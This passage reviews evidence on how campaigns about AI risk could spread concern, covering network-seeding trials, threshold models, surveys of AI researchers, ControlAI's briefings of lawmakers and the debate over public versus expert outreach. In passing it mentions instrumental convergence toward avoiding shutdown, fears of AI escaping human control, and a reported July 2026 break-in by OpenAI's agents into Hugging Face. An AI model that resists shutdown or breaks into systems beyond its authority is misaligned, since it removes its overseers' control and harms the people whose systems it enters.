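Both experiments paid people to match a partner, but most people lose little by disagreeing with a neighbour about AI. The trend in general concern doesn't look like a tipping process in polls. Well over a quarter of Americans were worried in Pew's first survey, yet concern has stalled at about half. Most worried Americans are not a committed minority in Centola and colleagues' sense, because they don't press their view in every conversation. The naming groups also had no confederates who defended the old name, whereas AI has committed enthusiasts.

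The games more closely resemble public acts that carry a personal risk, such as an engineer signing a letter that criticises her employer. A campaign might be able to remove the danger of going first by collecting signatures privately and publishing them only once 100 people have signed.

### Choosing the first people in villages and schools

Seeding means choosing the first people to inform or persuade so that a view or practice spreads from them. Several field trials have compared ways of choosing these people.

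For *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2021), Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues mapped who knew whom in 200 villages in Malawi and had two farmers in each village trained in a new planting method. Government agricultural staff chose the farmers as usual in some villages, while the researchers used the map to choose central farmers in others. In nearly half of the villages where the staff chose, nobody else had taken up the method after three years. Training central farmers helped the method spread, and the pattern fitted a complex contagion, in which many farmers need to learn from more than one person before they try something new.

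Mapping all the friendships in a community takes a lot of work. An easier method is to pick people at random, ask each to name a friend, and approach the friend. This works because people with many friends are more likely to be named. In a group of ten where one person knows all the others and they know only her, a randomly chosen member has 1.8 friends on average. The friend that member names has 8.2 on average, because nine times out of ten it is the woman who knows everyone.

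Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, compared ways of choosing whom to reach first in 32 Honduran villages. They gave the first people vouchers for multivitamins to pass on. Villagers redeemed 74% of the vouchers when the researchers started with named friends, 66% when they started with random people, and 61% when they started with the people most often named as contacts. Starting with the most popular people was therefore no better than starting with random people. For a second product, which purified water, starting with named friends had no clear advantage.

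In *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*, Airoldi and Christakis (2024) report a much larger trial with 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Some households received health education at home for 22 months, and the researchers varied both the share of households that received it and how they chose them. They measured 117 outcomes of what people knew, thought and did. When they started with friends whom villagers had named, they needed to teach fewer households for the whole village to reach a given level on an outcome. Effects reached friends of friends. Knowledge spread more readily than behaviour, and easy habits spread more than hard ones.

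A group that warns about AI could copy the method by asking its members to bring a friend whose judgement they trust. It should expect awareness to spread further than action, and results to be weaker than in Honduras, where health workers visited families for nearly two years and villagers could see what their neighbours did.

The first audience can also be children. *Children can foster climate change concern among their parents* (Lawson et al., 2019) reports a trial in North Carolina middle schools with 238 students and 292 parents. Some classes studied climate change, and their students' parents became more concerned about it than the parents of children in other classes. The effect was largest among fathers and conservatives, who had been the least concerned at first, and daughters seemed to persuade their parents more than sons did. The sample is small for comparing subgroups, so these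 differences are uncertain.

Parents may listen to a child because they don't suspect the child of a political motive, so children could be a way to reach adults who distrust campaigners. This approach might work for AI too, especially since many students use chatbots more than their parents do and can explain them. But a school lesson, unlike a campaign message, has to be balanced, and what children pass on can frighten them.

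### Amenable or resistant people first

Campaigns often begin with amenable people and leave resistant people for later. Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020) argue in *The promise and the peril of using social influence* that this is probably the worst strategy for a campaign that hopes its message will spread on its own. Their main example is female genital cutting, which some families continue partly because they fear that uncut daughters will struggle to marry. A family's threshold is the share of families that must give up the practice before that family will.

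Efferson and colleagues use Granovetter's equation and assume that the families a campaign persuades give up cutting for good. In one of their examples, the campaign persuades 20% of families. If these are the 20% with the lowest thresholds, nobody follows them, because every remaining family is waiting for a larger share of families to give up cutting first. If the campaign persuades a random 20% or the most resistant 20%, all the other families eventually give up cutting too.

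Persuading resistant families first lets the amenable ones follow their example. Starting with the amenable families instead directs persuasion at people who would have followed anyway, and leaves the most resistant families to be won over by example alone.

An invented town of 100 people shows how this could work for an AI law. Half the town is amenable and will support the law once 20% of people do. The other half is resistant and will support it once 60% do. A campaign can approach only 20 people. The table gives the final number of supporters.

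| Whom the campaign approaches | The message persuades everyone | The message persuades only half of the resistant people | The message persuades everyone, but the two halves never meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 amenable people | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 from each half | 100 | 15 | 60 |
| 20 resistant people | 100 | 10 | 20 |

If the message persuades everyone approached, starting with 20 amenable people brings in the other 30, but support then stops at 50, and the resistant half joins only at 60. Starting with 20 resistant people instead brings in all 50 amenable people, which raises support to 70, so the remaining 30 resistant people join too.

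The advantage disappears if resistant people are hard to persuade. With only ten converts, the campaign has too few supporters to move even the amenable half. This is a realistic worry. Efferson and colleagues cite a field experiment in 122 communities in Sudan, in which the people most in favour of female genital cutting were the least likely to respond.

Schimmelpfennig, Vogt and colleagues (2021) turn this into a rule for health campaigns in *Promotion of behavioural change for health in a heterogeneous population*. They advise campaigns not to target the most amenable people if a message works on everyone except the most resistant. If it works only on the most amenable, campaigns should start with them, but the real problem is that the message is weak. If nobody knows how attitudes vary, choosing people at random is fairly safe.

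More money can make the order matter less for the final result, but the order still affects how much support the campaign has if the money runs out early. Suppose the campaign in the second column can approach 40 people. It could approach 40 resistant people and persuade 20, or approach 20 amenable people and then 20 resistant ones. Either plan wins the whole town. But if the money runs out halfway, starting with amenable people leaves the campaign with 50 supporters, while starting with resistant people leaves it with only ten.

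The last column of the table covers homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. When the two halves never meet, each person looks only at their own half, so resistant converts can't influence amenable people. Choosing from both halves works best because it gives each half some initial converts. In Efferson and colleagues' simulations, a random sample was also the most reliable choice when people mostly knew others who shared their attitudes. They rank strategies by spillovers, the changes among people the campaign didn't persuade directly. What matters to a campaign is the total change, and counting that makes starting with amenable people look somewhat better.

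Whom the campaign approached usually mattered less than people's initial attitudes. If most people had low thresholds, change spread widely whoever went first, and if most had high ones, it hardly spread at all. The choice of audience made a big difference only between these extremes. Efferson and colleagues suggest a rough test of whether a community could tip. If people who live side by side already behave differently, social influence has probably already failed to make them behave alike. Within every age group and both parties, Americans are split over AI, so general concern may not spread much further by example.

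People who resist messages about AI risk may be more responsive than the resistant people in Sudan, since Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs shifted optimists' survey answers the most. That is much less than the permanent conversion that Efferson and colleagues assume, but it is a reason to test messages on sceptics before ruling them out as an audience.

Group identity can stop a new view or practice from spreading. In 1956, a council of local leaders in the Meru district of Kenya banned genital cutting, but many people saw the council as a tool of the colonial government. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls performed the cutting on each other with razor blades. In Efferson and colleagues' model, if people want to differ from a rival group as well as resemble their own, the two groups can settle on opposite practices and stay there. Americans could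 split over AI risk in the same way if worrying about it became associated with one party. A campaign that recruits its first supporters from both parties is somewhat protected against this, although respected supporters can make things worse if their own side thinks they are pandering to outsiders.

### Misjudging what other people think

People respond to what they believe others think, and they are often wrong about it. In a 2020 study by Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, most young married men in Riyadh privately agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many other men in the room agreed. The researchers told a random half the true figure. Among these men, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. A few months later, the wives of the men who were told the figure were also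 more likely to have applied for a job outside the home.

The correction changed behaviour without changing anyone's mind about whether women should work. Yanagizawa-Drott's (2026) review of research on changing norms in developing countries lists such misperceptions separately from failures to coordinate, and the remedies differ. Men in Riyadh needed to learn what other men thought, whereas Andreoni and colleagues' students mostly needed a signal for when to change together.

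People often make similar errors about climate change. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber found in 2022 that 66% to 80% of Americans supported major climate policies, but people guessed the figure was only 37% to 43%. Learning the real figure won't always lead to action, since backing a policy in a survey requires no sacrifice.

A campaign can look for the same gap on AI by asking people whether they support a law and what share of others they think support it. If they guess too low, the campaign can show the true figure to a random half and see whether more people in that half write to a lawmaker. If they guess too high, publishing the figure could reduce support. The figure also has to withstand scrutiny, so one from a campaigning organisation's opt-in poll would be a poor choice.

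Some true figures would discourage people. Gallup's polls, for example, show that very few people think AI is the country's most important problem. Someone who holds that view would probably benefit more from an introduction to three neighbours who share it than from a national statistic.

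## Researchers, lawmakers and community leaders as audiences

A campaign may do better to focus on a few thousand AI researchers and lawmakers than on millions of voters, because researchers and lawmakers can act on a warning themselves. A researcher can refuse to run a dangerous experiment, and a lawmaker can propose a law. Both also influence what other people think. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that people tend to follow their own party's politicians on polarised issues and pay less attention to the arguments. Religious leaders have no direct power over AI, but some influence the opinions of a whole congregation.

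### How worried AI researchers are

Surveys of AI researchers give very different impressions depending on the question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kestin and Soares report a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Depending on the wording, 38% to 51% of researchers in the same survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

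A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% named misinformation. Karanam concludes that extinction is not AI researchers' main worry.

The open-ended question comes closer to measuring which risks come to mind than how concerned researchers are about them. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance might still name misinformation, because it is already happening. The team also put related fears in separate categories. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, and 1% were about people losing the power to make decisions. With these included, up to 8% named a fear of this kind, about as many as named misinformation.

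More recent evidence is patchy. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists a 2024 round of the survey that asked for probabilities, but the results were still unpublished in October 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert surveyed in May and June 2026 gave a 62% chance that an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion by the end of 2050. Such an event would be much less severe than extinction, so the figure can't show whether the 5% has risen.

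Some of the most influential researchers already take catastrophic risk seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty counted automating AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, though academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) discuss the same danger in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose co-authors include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. A campaigner probably doesn't need to persuade people like these that the danger is real, and can discuss what their companies should do about it.

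### Talking to researchers

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of the arguments that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The researchers were divided on both. Some who disagreed expected ordinary testing to catch any problems, and many researchers assumed somebody else was dealing with the matter.

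Five or six months later, 51% of the researchers said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. ChatGPT had not come out yet, so it can't explain these answers. The figures are impressive for a single conversation, but they are self-reported, and there was no control group. A lasting effect on beliefs also may not mean greater concern.

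Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, had about 28 machine-learning researchers rate eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical pieces by others in their field, such as Jacob Steinhardt's series of posts, which they rated highest. They least liked a talk on existential risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. They often complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative, or that it dwelt on fear. Gates and Burns conclude that introductions popular with people already committed to AI safety may not work well on researchers.

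The ratings measured how much researchers liked, agreed with and learned from each piece, so they can't show which one changed the most minds. One reader of the results pointed out that the best-liked pieces were also less direct about extinction. A researcher may enjoy a gentle introduction without becoming more worried.

### Whether knowing the arguments causes concern

Many AI researchers don't know the standard arguments about AI risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that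 people overstate catastrophic risks from AI.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. If so, campaigners could win over many researchers just by explaining the ideas. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject.

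A few specialists could be responsible for most of the correlation. About 9% of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, who learn these terms as part of their job. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that the risks are overstated, while everyone else averaged about 3.29. The correlation that this difference would produce by itself is:

share × (1 − share) × gap in familiarity × gap in agreement ÷ (standard deviation of familiarity × standard deviation of agreement)

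Suppose that safety researchers scored two points higher for familiarity, on a scale from 0 to 4, and that the standard deviation of familiarity was 1.35. With Field's published figures for the rest, this gives:

0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.72) ÷ (1.35 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18

Under these assumptions, a correlation of nearly the observed size would appear even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else.

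Field also ran a small experiment to test whether reading about risks changes people's concern about AI. Participants read one of four randomly assigned texts: an essay on AI risk by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning mostly about other technologies, or a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but Field couldn't show that any text had an effect. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per text. With so few, the experiment could reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it was about a full point or more on the five-point scale, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, which is very different from knowing a subject well.

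A better experiment would offer conversations like Gates's to a random half of a list of researchers and survey both halves six months later. The list should include senior researchers, because Planck's principle is a weak reason to leave them out.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

Hatz and colleagues surveyed elected officials from American counties, towns and cities, 524 of them in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%, and among Democrats from 75% to 84%, so the gap between the parties halved. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

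ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and public concern rose by a similar amount at about the same time. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes, but news about AI is the obvious explanation. A campaign that had spent that year briefing local officials might have wrongly credited its briefings with the entire 18-point rise.

The surveys also suggest that officials could use a briefing. In the two surveys combined, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. Most didn't expect to make such decisions in the next few years, but local officials can still influence people with more power. Hatz and colleagues cite Seattle, whose AI guidelines helped shape Washington state law.

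### ControlAI's briefings of lawmakers

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), has been contacting British politicians since December 2024. Its staff email politicians they have never met, brief those who agree to talk, and ask them to sign a public statement.

lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, reports that about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings by May 5, 2026. By then 125 politicians had signed, of whom 93 sat in the two houses at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. That is roughly eight working days of staff time per signature. Of the politicians who weren't already supporters when they met ControlAI, 48.5% signed. This is not an independent evaluation. lgonza belongs to a group that ControlAI staff helped to found,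 and the figures come largely from ControlAI.

Signing commits a politician to fairly little. Signatories acknowledge that leading scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. They don't have to expect extinction themselves, or support a ban or any particular bill. The first point relies on the statement that researchers and company heads signed in 2023, so it is an example of how researchers' views can reach lawmakers.

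*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains that ControlAI meant the statement to raise awareness and build a coalition, and asked for more later, when its staff could make the case for a prohibition.

| Request | Supporters | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, by May 2026 | 125 politicians | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| Amendment to a bill, March 2026 | 11 MPs as co-sponsors | Power for a minister to order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency |
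| Letter to the prime minister, September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | A ban on building superintelligence in Britain, and an international agreement |

Journalists confirm some of this. Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that the letter's signatories included 15 former ministers and that the government refused to support the ban. *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, from Out-Law News, a law firm's news service, adds that ControlAI drew up the bill, that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it, and that bills of this type very rarely become law.

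The campaign also now has a well-connected messenger in Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who sits in the House of Lords. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, describes her as leading the effort for ControlAI. The Welsh MP Ben Lake has taken up the subject too. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, reports his plan to call for binding rules in a debate in October 2026. In November, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described him as due to lead the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI.

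ControlAI has since expanded abroad. Its *Superintelligent AI* reports that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers across Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, the head of its Canadian work, writing as Ishual (2026), reports personally briefing more than 135 of Canada's roughly 430 members of parliament and senators since July 2025. More than 40 Canadian lawmakers now publicly support ControlAI's Canadian statement.

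### What a signature is worth

ControlAI showed that a small team with no contacts can get meetings with lawmakers and that many of them will sign something. Its numbers don't measure how many lawmakers changed their minds. The 48.5% figure excludes lawmakers who ignored the email or declined to meet, and those who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more curious about it than most politicians.

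lgonza grants that some signatories might have reached similar views anyway, but argues that ControlAI must have been the major cause because lawmakers had spoken out so strongly only in Britain. That argument is weaker now. In the United States, Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, propose to outlaw superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years. ControlAI had a little over one full-time employee briefing Congress, and there is no sign that its briefings led to the bill. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the British and American bills to growing fear of AI escaping human control. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 came between ControlAI's May count and the September letter, so it may have persuaded some of the signatories.

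ControlAI signed up MPs more slowly than the People's Pledge, which recruited 87 in a year to support a referendum on the European Union. lgonza rates the two campaigns' pace as similar, counting about 94 politicians a year for ControlAI, but only about half of ControlAI's 93 supporters at Westminster were MPs, or roughly 46 in sixteen months. Campaigns can also lose supporters at an election. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 election.

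Most signatories also lack the power to change government policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbench MPs can ask questions, propose amendments and lobby ministers, but a government with a majority can usually ignore a few dozen of them.

ControlAI could measure its influence much better by randomising the order of its invitations. It could list 400 politicians it has never contacted, invite a random half this year, and leave the rest until next year. Parliaments publish speeches, questions and votes, so researchers could compare the two halves without surveying anyone. They should count everyone invited, including those who refuse to meet. In a hypothetical example, if 12% of the invited half spoke publicly about extinction from AI within a year,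 compared with 7% of the others, the invitations would account for five percentage points, or ten politicians. The true effect might be somewhat larger, because politicians who had a briefing could persuade colleagues in the other half.

### Religious and community leaders

There is much less evidence about outreach to religious leaders. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, and the organisations behind it include the Congress of Christian Leaders, the G20 Interfaith Forum Association, teachers' and actors' unions, ControlAI and the Seismic Foundation. This is good evidence that religious bodies will publicly join AI campaigners, but it doesn't show who approached whom or whether any congregation heard about the declaration.

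Pope Leo XIV is the most prominent religious leader to take up the subject. In May 2026 he devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to it. (An encyclical is a formal letter on Church teaching.) Campaigners should not be credited with this, because Leo spoke about AI within days of his election in 2025, when he explained that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had written about workers during the industrial revolution.

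Nobody seems to have measured whether the encyclical changed Catholics' views. The Institute for Family Studies found that American voters liked a quotation from Leo, but the quotation was anonymous, so the finding doesn't show what effect his authority had. Pollsters could compare the change in concern among Catholics since early 2026 with the change among Protestants. News such as the July break-in would probably have affected both groups about equally, so a larger rise among Catholics would suggest that the encyclical had some effect.

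A parish priest or imam may influence a congregation more than a document from Rome does, and local influence is easier to test. A campaign could recruit 60 clergy willing to speak about AI, have a random 30 speak this month, and survey all 60 congregations before the other 30 speak. This would show roughly how many people each leader persuades, which a campaign needs to know before it puts clergy ahead of other audiences.

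## Experts or the public first, present harms or extinction first

Campaigners disagree about whether to persuade experts and officials before the public, and whether to open a warning with harms people can already see or with extinction. Nobody seems to have run an experiment on either question, so the debate relies on arguments, case histories and a few focus groups.

### How the warnings spread

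Warnings about AI began in small technical circles. Eliezer Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the arrival of superintelligence, but began to focus on its dangers around 2000. For years he and a few others discussed them on mailing lists and blogs. They hardly chose this audience as a strategy, since few other people were interested.

The move to researchers and donors was more deliberate, and it sped up after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) reports that people working on AI safety kept the public out on purpose, partly because they feared that attention would start a race to build superintelligence. The article considers this fear reasonable, because Bostrom's book became a bestseller and helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were technologists and wealthy donors,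 the people the field was trying to reach, so the example is also a reason to be cautious about talking to elites.

In 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. The Center for AI Safety's open statement on extinction came soon afterwards. Campaigners planned the letters, but not the sudden public interest that put the letters in the news.

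The turn to mass audiences in 2025 was mostly planned. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Soares went on tour with it. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, drew about 300 people to a protest in London in February 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave campaigners an unplanned story.

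Experts therefore came first partly by accident, and we can't tell from history whether starting with the public would have worked better. Because experts came first, today's campaigners can tell the public that leading scientists share their worry, which nobody could have done in 2005.

### Starting with experts

Experts can find mistakes in an argument before millions of people hear it, and a warning that scientists have endorsed is harder to dismiss. Officials may also agree more easily on a technical subject before political parties take sides.

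Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, wants to be even more selective. He no longer wants to recruit large numbers of people and hope that something good comes of it, and now aims his outreach at the very best people. He thinks that a few people produce most of the progress on hard problems, and that people who need a softened message, or need to see others join first, can rarely think clearly about AI risk.

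However, nobody can reliably identify the best people in advance, and some of them will never hear the argument unless it circulates widely. Ngo admits that he needed a lot of reassurance from others before he joined the field. His advice also works better if the field needs ideas than if it needs votes, because ten brilliant researchers are little help to a senator who fears losing an election. About two years earlier, in a survey of 17 AI safety experts that Transformer describes, Ngo criticised the field for putting fundraising and back-room deals ahead of its public image. He said outsiders find it hard to tell such behaviour from a deliberate pursuit of power.

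A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* argues that mass protest is premature, like a climate protest in the mid-nineteenth century, because scientists agree about climate change but not about AI. But climate scientists had more than a century to reach agreement, and AI researchers may have much less. The researchers surveyed in 2023 were far from a consensus, but enough of them took extinction seriously to justify a public debate.

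Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), argues in much more detail against a public campaign. His first worry is that useful AI policies change as the technology changes, while movements find it hard to change their demands. A movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would now be making an unworkable demand, because companies passed that level long ago. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling, but there is no such figure for the risk of extinction.

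Leicht's example of a movement tied to one demand is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, whose supporters didn't move on to other causes in the years after the referendum. The example is weaker now, because Nigel Farage, one of the campaign's leaders, later attracted many of the same voters to a new party with new demands. Movements can evidently change course, though not always towards better policy.

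His second worry is credibility. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht thinks public opposition to the freeze mattered because senators believed it was genuine. A lawmaker who hears from 5,000 angry voters assumes that many more feel the same way. If a few rich donors turn out to have paid to organise the 5,000, that assumption no longer holds, and lawmakers may start to discount unprompted opposition too. Researchers funded by the same donors could also lose their reputation for sober advice when a protester says something foolish.

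Leicht favours narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as artists on copyright or workers on jobs. His model is Encode, a youth group that has supported laws against AI-generated images of child abuse. Such groups have less reason to stray from their purpose, and their mistakes do less damage to everyone else.

Party conflict over AI is getting harder to avoid, whether experts or the public hear the message first. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that people in both parties worry about AI, and that few Americans think either party handles the issue better. But in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 67% of Americans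 disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, which already gives his supporters and opponents a reason to take sides.

### Starting with the public

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, argued in 2025 that campaigners had convinced nearly everyone they were going to convince among researchers, officials and people who spend much of their time online. He thought more papers and demonstrations would achieve almost nothing, whereas most of the public had barely heard the argument and could put pressure on politicians.

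Ruthenis was probably wrong that researchers had stopped listening, since most of those Field surveyed were still unfamiliar with one of the standard arguments about AI risk. His point about pressure is better because it holds even if experts are still listening. Pressure matters because politicians can agree with a warning and still have no reason to act on it.

da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), give an example. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI at a conference in Brussels that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. Da Rui and Fournes wrote the piece to raise money for PauseAI, and asking for more public support can also be a polite way of saying no. Still, their explanation is plausible. ControlAI has persuaded many British politicians to sign a statement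 without a mass movement behind it, but a vote against a growing industry costs a politician much more than a signature does.

PauseAI also offers the best reply to Leicht's worry about shifting demands. It asks for a pause because a movement needs one clear demand, but it aims to organise voters who would support any serious safety policy. It is hard to know whether supporters would accept a different policy until their leaders propose one. To limit drift and polarisation, PauseAI keeps its protests mainstream in tone and refuses to work with groups it expects to encourage violence. These safeguards have never been tested on a large crowd, because PauseAI is small and has spent less than $600,000 in three years across more than 15 countries.

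Both sides appeal to the shortage of time. Briefing a lawmaker takes an hour, while building a movement takes years, which seems to favour starting with experts. Da Rui and Fournes favour starting with the public because they expect a shocking event to create a brief opportunity for political change that only an existing movement can use. Within months of the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany decided to close all its nuclear power stations, while Britain, which had a much weaker anti-nuclear movement, didn't. The two countries differ in many other ways, but the example shows why a campaign that expects a disaster might start recruiting before it happens.

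Transformer argues that AI safety advocates raised the alarm before they had a broad coalition to turn people's anxiety and anger into political action. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI. Transformer suggests that the attack, and some people's delight at it, may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm first.

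One attack is very weak evidence for that. Transformer notes that decades of alarm about the climate haven't led to the violence against oil executives that one might have expected. A coalition is also hard to assemble before anyone is alarmed. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, makes the more convincing part of the argument. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the groups that are organised when it does will shape the law.

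Leicht replies that a coalition covering every issue will drop extinction in favour of more popular causes. A reader of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* cites Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data centre construction as a counterexample. The bill would also ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without laws against existential risks from AI. But Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026, so expert persuasion may explain that clause better than popular pressure does.

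The case for waiting until experts agree was much stronger in 2014 than it is now. Well-known scientists have already endorsed the warning, and the public has formed opinions without waiting for campaigners. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Leicht's objections remain good advice about how to approach the public, especially that researchers should keep their funding separate from protest groups' funding.

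### From everyday harms to rules on catastrophe

A campaign that does address the public still has to choose what to mention first. Jobs and children did best and extinction worst in Seismic's message test, and Trippenbach and colleagues propose a route from the popular themes to rules that also cover the unpopular one:

1. Campaigners mobilise people over harms close to home.
2. Lawmakers hear demands for action from many different groups at once.
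3. They respond with general rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.
4. Regulators later use the same powers and skills against catastrophic risks.

A teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could lead people to demand protection for children at first, but a law that makes companies test their models before release could later cover tests for more dangerous abilities. Trippenbach and colleagues draw on the example of environmental policy, which grew out of separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy.

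The third step is the weakest. Lawmakers can satisfy angry parents with age limits, parental controls or warning labels, none of which helps control a more capable system. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that companies can also portray the campaign as a moral panic. They think campaigners can prevent this only by presenting each harm as a sign that AI needs general rules, and by continuing to push after the first law passes.

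The European Union adopted a narrow AI rule and delayed broader ones in the same amendment to its AI Act. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or later.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, offers Britain's Online Safety Act as a more encouraging precedent. Public anger grew after the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The resulting law went well beyond her case, and the government has since extended it to chatbots. This is good evidence that a law prompted by one harm can grow, but this one grew to cover other harms from online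 services. Going from chatbots that hurt children to systems that escape control is a much larger step, and the essay admits that nobody has shown AI laws can make it.

California passed laws on both subjects in 2025, one on companion chatbots and another requiring the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The first may not have led to the second, since according to the essay, a stronger bill on frontier developers had reached the governor a year earlier, before he signed any chatbot law, and he vetoed it. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on frontier AI, and Illinois requires annual audits by outsiders. Trippenbach and colleagues call mobilisation over everyday harms necessary for such rules, but judging by these states, addressing catastrophic risk directly also seems able to work, at least for fairly modest rules.

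The choice depends on how likely each campaign is to produce a law and how likely that law is to cover catastrophic risks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a campaign about children has a 40% chance of producing a law, and a quarter of such laws would also cover catastrophic risks. The chance of a law that covers them is then 0.40 × 0.25, or 10%. A campaign about extinction has only an 8% chance of producing a law, but that law would certainly cover them. The campaign about children is therefore slightly more likely to produce a law that covers catastrophic risks, but it would be less likely to if fewer than a fifth of such laws covered them. Campaigners who care about children for their own sake have a further reason to choose it, since even a narrow law would achieve something.

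The indirect route also depends on allies who may not want to join. In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, urges people who care about AI's present harms to resist the political label "AI safety". Chen fears it will lead to a technical bureaucracy that leaves companies free to keep taking people's data. Others may join because they worry about jobs, and later feel that campaigners misled them about the real aim. *AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* proposes concentration of power as common ground, because people who fear extinction and people who resent technology billionaires can both sincerely object to it.

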